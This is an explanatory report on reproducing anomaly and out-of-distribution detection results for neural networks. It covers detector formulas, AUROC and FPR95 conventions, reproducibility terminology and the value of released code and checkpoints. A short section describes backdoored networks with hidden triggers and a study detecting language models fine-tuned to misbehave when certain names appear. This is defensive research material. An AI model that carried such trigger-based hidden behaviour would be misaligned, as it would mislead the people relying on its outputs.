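# Reproducing anomaly detection results for neural networks: released code, fixed pre-trained models and hardware reporting

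## What an anomaly detection experiment on a neural network consists of

An anomaly detector for a neural network gives each input to the network a score, higher for more unusual inputs, and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. Detectors are needed because a classifier with ten classes puts every image into one of the ten, including images that belong in none, often with high apparent confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network for recognising handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

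Papers on detectors usually report their results as one or two percentages. To reproduce these, another researcher needs the code, the exact trained network and sometimes details of the hardware. Following one experiment from start to finish is the easiest way to see why each matters.

The experiment starts with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and automobiles. Researchers then show it photographs of house numbers from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset. The CIFAR-10 images are in-distribution, meaning they are the kind of input the network was trained on. The house numbers are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector should flag them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection"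 and reusing existing datasets as the anomalies. Earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on proprietary or low-quality data.

### The training data and the network

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on the training images. After 100 passes through the data, the network labelled 94.21% of the test images correctly. The weights from such a run are saved in a file called a checkpoint. The detectors below are all post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without changing its weights.

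For these detectors the network falls into two parts. Everything up to the last layer but one turns an image $x$ into a list of 512 numbers, its feature vector $f(x)$. The final layer turns the features into ten class scores, the logits, one for each class $c$:

$$\ell_c(x) = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are weights learned in training. A detector that uses only the logits is logit-based, and one that uses the network's internal activations, such as $f(x)$, is feature-based.

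### Three detectors

The simplest detector is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the detector keeps the largest, with a minus sign so that higher means more unusual:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}(x)}}$$

If a three-class network gives one image logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94. If it gives a second image logits of 2, 1 and 1, the largest probability is 0.58, so the second image counts as more unusual. *Igeood* (2022) uses the same formula without the minus sign and flags an image when the probability is at or below the threshold. This detector is logit-based and needs no fitting.

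Sun and colleagues proposed a feature-based detector that measures how far an image lies from the training images. It first scales each feature vector to length one, $z(x) = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert_2$, and then takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the 50,000 scaled training vectors. For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$, chosen from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000 by a validation procedure. In a test on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, leaving out the scaling raised their main error rate (FPR95, defined below) by 61 percentage points. Normal images tend to have longer feature vectors than anomalous ones, so without scaling two normal images can end up far apart.

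The Mahalanobis detector is also feature-based, but it replaces the stored training vectors with a statistical summary of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

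$N$ is the number of training images and $N_c$ the number with label $c$. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

A deviation of a given size adds much more to the score along a direction in which the training images vary little than along one in which they vary a lot.

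Both feature-based detectors therefore need the training images as well as the network. The nearest-neighbour detector keeps all 50,000 vectors, while the Mahalanobis detector needs only ten means and a 512-by-512 matrix because it assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues argue for this assumption on the grounds that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Sun and colleagues tested their network's features for normality, and every class failed at the 5% significance level. The Mahalanobis detector still beats their nearest-neighbour detector on house numbers, so a false assumption does not necessarily make a detector bad.

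"Mahalanobis detector" can also refer to an extended version of the formula above. Lee and colleagues shift each input slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal before scoring it, and they combine scores from several layers of the network. On a 34-layer ResNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain formula detected 54.51% of the house numbers and the full version 96.42%. They tuned both refinements on 1,000 images from each dataset, so the full version relied on having sample house numbers in advance.

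### Test sets, scores and the threshold

The normal test set must contain only images that were not used in training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, sets aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and keeps 9,000 for testing. It classes SVHN as "far" from CIFAR-10, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenes. Its "near" sets show objects from other classes and are harder to detect. Near sets also need cleaning. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of them, Tiny ImageNet, because of overlap with CIFAR.

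The network then processes every test image, and the detector assigns each a score. Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, which can be chosen using only normal data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for the nearest-neighbour detector: compute the $k$-th neighbour distance of each of the $n$ reference images, sort the distances in ascending order, and take the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms. With 50,000 reference images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 47,500th distance. The actual false alarm rate may exceed 5% if the reference images are the training images, because the network has already adapted to them.

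### AUROC and FPR95

Many papers never commit to a threshold, because their headline metric doesn't need one. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. The two definitions give the same number.) For $m$ normal scores $u_i$ and $n$ anomalous scores $v_j$:

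$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[v_j > u_i] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[v_j = u_i]\Bigr)$$

Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four anomalous images score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. There are 16 ways to pair a normal image with an anomalous one. The anomalous scores 0.4 and 0.5 are each higher than three of the normal scores, and 0.7 and 0.9 are each higher than all four. So 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

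AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 0.9 to 900 would leave it at 0.875. Papers that score normality instead of unusualness get the same AUROC if they also treat the normal images as the positive class, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. Flipping the sign of the scores without swapping the classes would give 0.125.

FPR95 is the error rate on one class at the threshold that correctly handles 95% of the other, so its value depends on which class the 95% applies to. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass, then report the share of anomalous images that also pass. The alternative is to catch 95% of the anomalies and report the share of normal images flagged. The example has only four scores per class, so reaching 95% requires handling all four correctly. Accepting all the normal images puts the threshold at 0.6, which lets through the anomalies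 scored 0.4 and 0.5, for an FPR95 of 50%. Catching all the anomalies puts the threshold just below 0.4, which flags only the normal image scored 0.6, for an FPR95 of 25%.

Published definitions can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class and define FPR95 as the false positive rate at a true negative rate of 95%. Taken literally, this makes FPR95 5% for every detector, because the false positive and true negative rates always add up to 100%. They presumably meant one of the two versions above.

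Sun and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same ResNet-18. The table gives their results, in percent, for house numbers and for Places365, a set of scene photographs.

| Detector | SVHN: FPR95 | SVHN: AUROC | Places365: FPR95 | Places365: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.66 | 91.25 | 62.46 | 88.64 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 27.97 | 95.48 | 47.84 | 89.93 |
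| Mahalanobis | 9.24 | 97.80 | 83.50 | 69.56 |

The Mahalanobis detector is the best of the three when the anomalies are house numbers and the worst when they are scenes, even with the same weights and normal images, so a detection result is close to meaningless unless it names the anomalous dataset.

Both metrics also leave out how rare anomalies are in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a house number and the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector catches 72% of the house numbers, but the 999 normal inputs produce about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in 70 is correct.

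### Other kinds of anomaly

The experiment keeps the same overall structure when the anomalies are adversarial inputs rather than images from another dataset, but some of its parts change. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The attacker usually computes the alteration from the network's own weights, so the anomalous test set depends on the network as well as the method of attack. Lee and colleagues trained their layer weights on examples of an attack called DeepFool and detected DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 91.57%. When they trained the weights on a simpler attack instead, the AUROC for DeepFool fell to 78.06%.

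A network with a backdoor has been trained to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare codeword in a text. In a backdoor experiment, the anomalous inputs are those that contain the trigger. The experiment has to use a backdoored network because the trigger doesn't cause the misbehaviour in a clean one.

The anomaly can also lie in how a network arrives at its output, even if the input looks ordinary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions properly when the prompt contained one of a set of "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. Their trusted data, the counterpart of the CIFAR-10 training images, were easy questions with Alice-like names. They fitted detectors to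 the models' activations on these prompts. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, because the data were not divided into classes as CIFAR-10 is. The test prompts were harder questions with names absent from the trusted data, and AUROC measured how well the scores separated prompts with Bob-like names from those with Alice-like names. The best average AUROC, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, came from a detector that also had access to the unlabelled test prompts. Johnston and colleagues excluded cases in which a model had failed to learn the faulty behaviour, because these contained no anomaly to find.

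### Where code, checkpoint and hardware enter

*PyTorch-OOD*, by Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, describes a software library of detectors and divides anomaly detection experiments into three stages: training a network, building a detector on it, and evaluating the detector. In the first stage, the code determines the training procedure and how the images are prepared. In the second, it determines the scoring formula and its $k$ or layer weights, and in the third, how the test images are split and which version of FPR95 is used.

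The checkpoint comes between the first stage and the second. All logits and features are computed with its weights, and the stored training vectors, class means and covariance matrix are valid only for those weights. A researcher without the file has to train a new network, and Kirchheim and colleagues list the random initial weights and the shuffling of the training data among the reasons identical code can give different results.

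Hardware does the arithmetic, both during training and whenever the network processes an image for the detector. Some of the low-level routines are nondeterministic, so unless the user switches them off, the same calculation can give different results from one run to the next. If the paper reports how long the detector takes per image, that time also depends on the hardware.

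## What counts as reproducing a detector's result

Suppose a second team runs the nearest-neighbour detector on images of house numbers and gets an AUROC of 93.5%, where Sun and colleagues reported 95.48%. Whether the team has reproduced the result depends on whose code and whose network it used, and on what claim Sun and colleagues meant the number to support. Researchers disagree about what the terms for these different cases mean.

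### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to computer science papers whose results another team has confirmed. Under its 2016 terms, a team "replicated" a result if it used the original authors' code and data, and "reproduced" it if it built everything itself. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the ACM announced that it was swapping the two definitions to match usage outside computing, so badges from before and after the change use the same words in opposite senses.

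The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducing differently, as recomputing a result with the same data, code and conditions. Replicating means running a new study of the same question with newly collected data. Under these definitions, a team that rewrites a detector from its description and runs it on the same CIFAR-10 images is neither reproducing nor replicating the result. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, uses a separate term for this case.

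| If another team gets the result with | ACM until 2020 | ACM since 2020 | National Academies | Pineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the authors' code and the same data | replicable | reproducible | reproducible | reproducible |
| its own code and the same data | reproducible | replicable | no term | robust |
| its own code and new data | reproducible | replicable | replicable | generalisable |

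Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) propose another scheme, with five terms, in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, still reserve "reproducibility" for independent work with a changed method or dataset. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) defines it as a mathematical property of an algorithm, not of an experiment. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight topics under the one label. The most common, at 19.8% of the papers, was how to decide which of two or more methods is better.

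From here on, this report uses Raff and colleagues' definitions, which build on the ACM's current terms. Authors *repeat* a result when they obtain it again with their own code and data. A different team *reproduces* it with the authors' code and data. A different team *replicates* it with different code, different data or both. A team that trains a new network with the authors' training script is still reproducing the result, but it should say that its checkpoint is different.

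### What the second team has to work from

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, uses "reproducibility" for reproducing and replicating alike, and sorts attempts by the material that the original authors share:

- R1 (description): only the text.
- R2 (code): the text and the code.
- R3 (data): the text and the data.
- R4 (experiment): the text, the code and the data.

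A detector paper that uses CIFAR-10 and SVHN is usually R3 even if its authors release nothing, because anyone can download both datasets. The download isn't enough if the authors altered a dataset and didn't publish the altered version. For example, others can't recreate the test set that Zhang and colleagues used without a list of the images they removed from Tiny ImageNet.

The checkpoint doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it is an output of training but an input to a post-hoc detector, like the test images. Two detector papers can therefore both be R4 even if only one provides the checkpoint a second team needs to score images with the original network. It makes sense to record "R4 with checkpoint" or "R4 without checkpoint".

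Gundersen argues that sharing more material makes a result easier to reproduce but narrows what reproducing it proves. Running the same code on the same data confirms the conclusion only for that code and data, while reaching the same conclusion with new code and new data shows that it doesn't depend on the originals. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes the trade-off in similar terms, with R1 strong on generality and weak on reproducibility. This is not a good reason to withhold code, because a second team can support the broader conclusion by writing its own version whether or not the original is available. Gundersen also notes that full release lets others replace one part of an experiment at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

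Text alone is also a poor guide to what the authors did, as the faulty definition of FPR95 by Zhang and colleagues illustrates.

### Identical scores or the same conclusion

Gundersen separates the outcome of an experiment from its analysis and interpretation. For a detector, the outcome is the list of scores, one per test image. The analysis turns the scores into an AUROC or FPR95. The interpretation is the conclusion, for instance that nearest neighbours detect house numbers better than the maximum softmax probability does.

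An experiment is *outcome reproducible* if the second team gets identical scores. It is *analysis reproducible* if the scores differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. Gundersen adds a looser degree, *interpretation reproducible*, for experiments that lead to the same conclusion even though the analysis differs, such as when the second team computes FPR95 instead of AUROC. A label can combine the degree with the type of material. For example, OR4 means identical outcomes from text, code and data, and IR1 means the same conclusion from the text alone.

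A second team can match the published AUROC without reproducing the scores, because AUROC depends only on their order. To check whether its scores match, the team needs the original ones, which take up only 40 kilobytes for 10,000 scores at four bytes each.

Identical results can be hard to get even with the same pipeline, random seed and GPU hardware. In *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025), researchers retrained TRUNK, an image classifier made of many small networks arranged in a tree, under these conditions and got a different tree. They then found the parameter the tree was sensitive to, adjusted it, and got a comparable tree with comparable accuracy.

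### Three claims and their tests

The AUROC of 95.48% can support at least three claims of increasing ambition.

The *score claim* is that this detector reaches an AUROC of 95.48% on this checkpoint. To test it, a second team loads the checkpoint, runs the detector on the same images and compares the AUROC. A newly trained network can't be used to test this claim because its weights are different.

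The *comparison claim* is that one detector beats another. To reproduce it, the second team has to run both detectors on the same network and the same images and compare their AUROCs, neither of which needs to match the published value. The comparison also has to be fair, and rerunning the original code doesn't ensure that. Raff and colleagues describe a case from metric learning, a field that trains networks to measure similarity. Papers there had compared new methods with older ones while also changing the network's layers and the training algorithm, which made the new methods look much better than they were. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the same inflated gap. With detectors, the usual danger is unequal tuning. For example, the full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had sample images of house numbers to tune on, whereas the maximum softmax probability has nothing to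 tune.

The *generality claim* is that the detector works on networks of this kind. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, distinguish a model (an architecture with its usual random initialisation) from an instance (one set of trained weights). They hold that science is mainly concerned with models, and that a conclusion about a model is very weak if it rests on a single instance. Testing the generality claim therefore requires training several networks from different seeds. If the claim is meant to cover other architectures or training data, the test has to include those too.

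Suppose a detector scores 2 points higher than another detector on the released checkpoint, and a second team reproduces this result exactly. The team then trains five more networks, on which the lead is 2, 1, −1, 3 and 0 points. The score claim holds, and so does the comparison claim for the released checkpoint. The generality claim is doubtful, because the average lead is only 1 point and the detector loses on one of the five networks and ties on another.

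### Four hard cases

First, a second team may run the authors' script and get the same AUROC. This is a reproduction, and it supports the score claim, but how strongly depends on what the script does. A script that computes the AUROC from stored scores tests only that last step. One that loads the checkpoint and scores the images also tests the detector, and one that starts with training tests nearly everything. None of them tests the generality claim unless it trains networks from new seeds.

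Suppose that every detector's AUROC comes out two points lower, with the ranking unchanged. On a new checkpoint this is unremarkable, and it supports the comparison claim but isn't evidence for or against the score claim. On the original checkpoint and images it is a warning sign. With 10,000 normal and 10,000 anomalous images there are 100 million pairs, so a drop of two points means that at least two million pairs have changed order. Rounding errors can reverse only pairs with almost equal scores, so the more likely explanation is a difference in preprocessing, in the test images or in the checkpoint file. The result is analysis reproducible in Gundersen's terms in both cases, so that label alone isn't enough for detectors.

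A rerun can also come close to a paper's numbers and still contradict its conclusion. Suppose a paper reports 95.5% for detector A and 95.3% for detector B, and a rerun on a new network gives 95.3% and 95.4%. Each number is within 0.2 points of the original, so a reader who compared them one at a time would probably call the rerun a success. But if the paper concluded that A is the better detector, the rerun contradicts it. If the paper concluded only that A does about as well as B with fewer computing resources, the rerun supports it on accuracy.

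The last case is a faithful rerun that repeats a bug. Suppose the authors' script rescales the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 images from 0–255 to 0–1, but not those of the house-number images. The detector may then separate the two sets almost perfectly because of the difference in scale. Everyone who runs the script will get the same excellent AUROC, but it won't show how well the detector described in the paper works.

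Pineau and colleagues report that some researchers objected to the NeurIPS code policy for this reason. They agree that released code may be wrong and that reimplementing a method from its description has significant value, but they argue that the code still makes a result much easier to verify. The National Academies make a similar point and mention an economist whose attempt to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a widely used statistics program. For a detector, the best check is probably to write a second version from the paper and compare its scores with those from the original code, image by image. In the pixel example, the CIFAR-10 scores would agree and the house number scores would not, which would narrow the search for the cause.

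### Stating a tolerance before the rerun

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires results to agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, but they need not match exactly. Any differences should leave the paper's main claims unchanged. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, which covers artifact evaluation at computer systems conferences, also requires agreement "within the allowed tolerance". Neither specifies a numerical tolerance, and no single value would suit every claim.

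The team should choose its tolerance and the adjustments it will permit before seeing the result, because afterwards it can nearly always find a tolerance that the result meets. The researchers who retrained TRUNK changed a parameter after they saw a mismatch. This was a sensible way to find the cause, but it makes the eventual agreement weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt.

The tolerance can be very tight for a score claim on the original checkpoint. A published 95.48% could be anywhere from 95.475% to 95.485%, so the team has to allow for that rounding and for any variation it sees when it scores the same images several times.

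A new checkpoint calls for more room, and the right amount depends on how much results vary between training runs. If the authors trained $k$ networks and report a mean AUROC $\bar a$ with standard deviation $s$, and the values are roughly normally distributed, one further run should fall in the following range 95% of the time:

$$\bar a \pm t_{k-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Suppose five networks gave a mean of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Then $t_4 = 2.78$ and the range is 95.5 ± 1.8, or 93.7% to 97.3%. The second team's 93.5% would fall just outside it. If the authors trained only one network, they have no $s$ to report, so the second team can't calculate a range. Bouthillier and colleagues complain that deep learning papers seldom give confidence intervals, so others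 can't judge whether a new value is statistically similar.

A fixed tolerance in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase in errors when the original score is high. A fall in AUROC from 70% to 68% raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 30% to 32%, while a fall from 99.5% to 97.5% raises it from 0.5% to 2.5%, which is five times as many errors.

For a comparison claim, the tolerance applies to the difference between the detectors. The team might require detector A to lead by at least half a point, averaged over five networks, on each anomalous dataset where the original paper reported a lead. The team also has to decide how many comparisons may fail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), a replication study of 30 papers, counted a study as a full success only if every experiment agreed with the original. An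 earlier study by Raff required at least 75% of a paper's claims to be reproduced. Three detectors on two datasets give six pairwise comparisons, so a rerun that reversed one of them would pass at 75% but fail under a rule that required all six.

### What bitwise repetition is worth

Two runs are bitwise identical if every stored digit of their results agrees. The main reason to require this is that it helps researchers find errors. If unchanged code always gives unchanged scores, any difference after an edit comes from the edit. Without that guarantee, a researcher who changes the preprocessing and sees the AUROC fall by 0.1 points can't tell whether the change caused the drop.

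Auditors have a similar interest in exact agreement. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout started the movement for reproducible research in the 1990s because, as the National Academies recount, small mistakes in code can lead to serious errors in published results. He wanted researchers to share their data and code so that others could recompute everything. The National Academies consider bitwise agreement a reasonable expectation for most computations, but they accept a range of variation where the numerical methods make exact agreement unrealistic. An exact match is also easy to interpret because it shows that the released files produce the published table. A near match leaves open whether the authors used another version of the code or a slightly different checkpoint.

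Bouthillier and colleagues think that this kind of agreement is weak evidence for the scientific claim. They imagine a researcher who ranks several architectures, then retrains them and finds a different winner because the random seed was not fixed. Fixing the seed, the usual remedy, brings back the original winner every time, but the conclusion then applies only to that seed. In their own experiments, the ranking often changed with the seed. They separate *methods reproducibility*, where the original code gives the same results, from *inferential reproducibility*, where a different experimental set-up leads to the same conclusion. They argue that sharing code does nothing to ensure the second. Gundersen is harsher, writing that when other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, someone else has merely pushed a button, which has "little if any value".

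That is too harsh for a score claim, because an identical rerun can reveal missing files, undocumented steps and numbers that the authors copied wrongly into a table. For a generality claim Gundersen is right, because an identical rerun adds no new network to the evidence. Bouthillier and colleagues also value exact reruns for exploratory research, where working code lets others build on an idea quickly.

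A team can meet both aims by training ten networks from ten recorded seeds, so that others can rerun each one and see how much the results vary. Bouthillier and colleagues trained each of their architectures from ten seeds on every dataset, and released their code, the data they generated and packaged software environments for rerunning the experiments.

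## What released code settles and what it leaves open

A team that rebuilds a detector from its published description has to guess at every step the description leaves out. An example from astronomy shows how much such guesses can change a result. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an attempt to reproduce published findings with AI agents. For one paper, the researchers ran 12 versions of the analysis, chosen in advance, that differed in how they selected objects, masked parts of the sky and corrected the measurements behind the distances. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. The original paper did give the crucial correction, but the agents did not connect it with the result until the analysis had shown its effect.

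Descriptions of detectors have similar gaps. Code fills them, because a program can't run until someone has made each choice.

### Decisions that the text rarely fixes

A paper may say that its detector uses the output of "the last convolutional block" without saying whether that output is averaged first. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the block produces 512 numbers at each position of a 4-by-4 grid, or 8,192 in all, and the network then averages over the grid to get a 512-number feature vector. A nearest-neighbour detector can use either the full output or the average, but the distances will differ. With a language model, anyone reproducing the result also needs to know which position in the prompt the activations come from.

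Image normalisation is easy to get wrong without noticing. The code typically rescales pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, and these constants have to match the ones used in training. If the original code divides by 0.25 and the reproduction divides by 0.20, every normalised pixel ends up 25% further from zero. The network will probably still classify most images correctly, but all the features will have shifted. Resizing causes similar trouble. SVHN images are already 32 by 32 pixels, but the scene photographs in Places365 are much larger, and different routines for shrinking them blur the details differently.

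The Mahalanobis detector needs the inverse of a covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if some feature never varies on the training images. A common fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry. This looks too minor to mention in a paper, but it can reverse the order of two images. Suppose the features vary independently along two directions, $u$ with variance 1 and $v$ with variance 0.0001. Image A lies 2 units from the class mean along $u$, and image B lies 0.05 units from it along $v$:

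$$s(A) = \frac{2^2}{1} = 4, \qquad s(B) = \frac{0.05^2}{0.0001} = 25$$

Adding 0.01 to both variances changes the scores to

$$s(A) = \frac{2^2}{1.01} \approx 3.96, \qquad s(B) = \frac{0.05^2}{0.0101} \approx 0.25$$

The ranking of the two images is now reversed, with B the less unusual one. Other details of the estimate don't affect the results. For example, dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ when computing the covariance multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

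Readers need to know which images the authors used to tune hyperparameters such as the $k$ of the nearest-neighbour detector. "We selected $k$ on a validation set" leaves open whether that set contained any of the test anomalies. If it did, the result is inflated. Suppose ten values of $k$ have the same true AUROC, and measuring each on the test set adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten will look about 0.8 points better than it is, on average, because the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all ten values are tested on the same images and their errors are therefore correlated.

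The choice of anomalous images matters too. SVHN has 26,032 test images, and a team might use a random 1,000 of them to save time. With a true FPR95 of 28%, roughly what Sun and colleagues reported for the nearest-neighbour detector, the sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Two teams that draw different samples will therefore differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, even with identical detectors and thresholds. Publishing the images or a list of their file names removes this problem. *In or Out?* (2023) provides 400 image files for each of its simple synthetic tests of OOD detectors, one of which uses single-colour images. It suggests counting a test as failed when the false positive rate exceeds 10%. Some detectors mostly pass the single-colour test but fail completely on black images, so a team that generated its own single-colour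 images could get a different result by including more black ones.

### One set of scores, several results

The last decision is how to compute the metric. In the earlier example, the four normal images scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the four anomalous ones scored 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose a paper reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 75%.

If the normal images are the positive class, the detector has to accept three of the four, which puts the threshold at 0.3. No anomaly scores that low, so the false positive rate is 0%. If the anomalies are the positive class, the detector has to catch three of the four anomalies, which puts the threshold just below 0.5. It then also flags the normal image that scored 0.6, so the false positive rate is 25%.

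| Metric on the same eight scores | Normal images positive | Anomalies positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at 75% | 0% | 25% |
| False positive rate at 95% | 50% | 25% |
| Average precision | 0.917 | 0.888 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Treating normal images as positive gives a lower error rate than the other convention at 75% and a higher one at 95%, so neither convention always makes results look better. Readers can't convert between the conventions from the published percentage alone.

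Average precision, another common metric, also depends on the convention. To compute it, one ranks the images from most to least likely to be positive, notes at each true positive what share of the images so far are positive, and averages these shares. Average precision also depends on how many images of each class the test includes. Including every normal image twice lowers the average precision for anomalies from 0.888 to 0.817 but leaves the AUROC at 0.875.

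Even AUROC can vary with the code, because implementations may handle tied scores differently and the maximum softmax probability can produce many ties. If the highest of ten logits exceeds each of the others by 20 or more, the largest probability is within 0.00000002 of 1. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds this to exactly 1, so all such images get the same score. AUROC compares pairs of one normal and one anomalous image and should count a tied pair as half, but a hand-written routine may count only the pairs in which the anomaly scores strictly higher. If 10% of pairs are tied, that routine gives an AUROC 5 points too low.

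If each of these six decisions (layer, normalisation, covariance, tuning, images and metric) has two plausible readings, the same description fits $2^6 = 64$ different experiments, and a working script implements one of them.

### Thirty papers, 40 hours each

Gundersen and colleagues tested whether released code helps other researchers get the same results. They searched Scopus, a publication database, for empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and selected the ten most cited from each year. They allowed up to 40 hours of focused work per paper and didn't contact the authors, because they thought the documentation should contain everything necessary. They didn't attempt eight of the 30 papers, which required new data or special hardware.

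| What they found online | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

These counts come from the version in the AAAI conference proceedings. In Gundersen and colleagues' preprint, the results table lists one full success and nine partial ones, but the abstract lists six full and five partial.

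Overall, 11 of the 22 papers (50%) were at least partly reproduced. The rates that others usually quote are 86% for papers with code and data (6 of 7) and 33% for papers with data only (5 of 15). If one more paper with code had failed, 86% would have become 71%. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) run from 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%, so they overlap. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The evidence looks stronger when only full successes count, because 5 of 7 against 1 of 15 is a gap that chance would produce about 0.4% of the time.

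A paper counts as a "full success" if every experiment the team finished agreed with the original, even if it left others unfinished. For the five papers with code, the team finished between 10% (one of ten) and 86% of the experiments. Completing more experiments gives a team more chances to find a disagreement. For one paper that released only data, the team completed all 46 experiments and about a quarter failed, so the paper counts as a partial success.

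The study is also correlational. Authors who release code may write clearer papers or use methods that are easier to run. The study's rules probably widened the gap further, because if a paper had code, only the experiments the code covered were eligible.

Other studies found quite different rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite three whose authors could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of results by running released material. Raff, by contrast, reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues point out that he chose papers relevant to his own software library and worked on them over several years, so he had more relevant experience than their team. Code probably helps a great deal, but 86% isn't a reliable forecast for a new paper. It is even less reliable for a detector paper, because the sample behind it ends in 2016, the year Hendrycks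 and Gimpel published their baseline. The sampled papers are also unusually prominent, with a median of 1,666 citations, which Gundersen and colleagues think probably makes their estimate too high.

### Bad documentation of code and of data

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 types of problem and how often each occurred in papers they failed to reproduce. Some of their results are below, with the rounded proportions converted to counts.

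| Problem | Papers affected | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset differs from the version online | 5 | 5 |
| No description of the training, validation and test split | 4 | 4 |
| Preprocessed data not released | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Method code released without experiment code | 5 | 1 |
| Unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
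| No random seeds | 4 | 0 |
| Poorly documented code | 1 | 0 |

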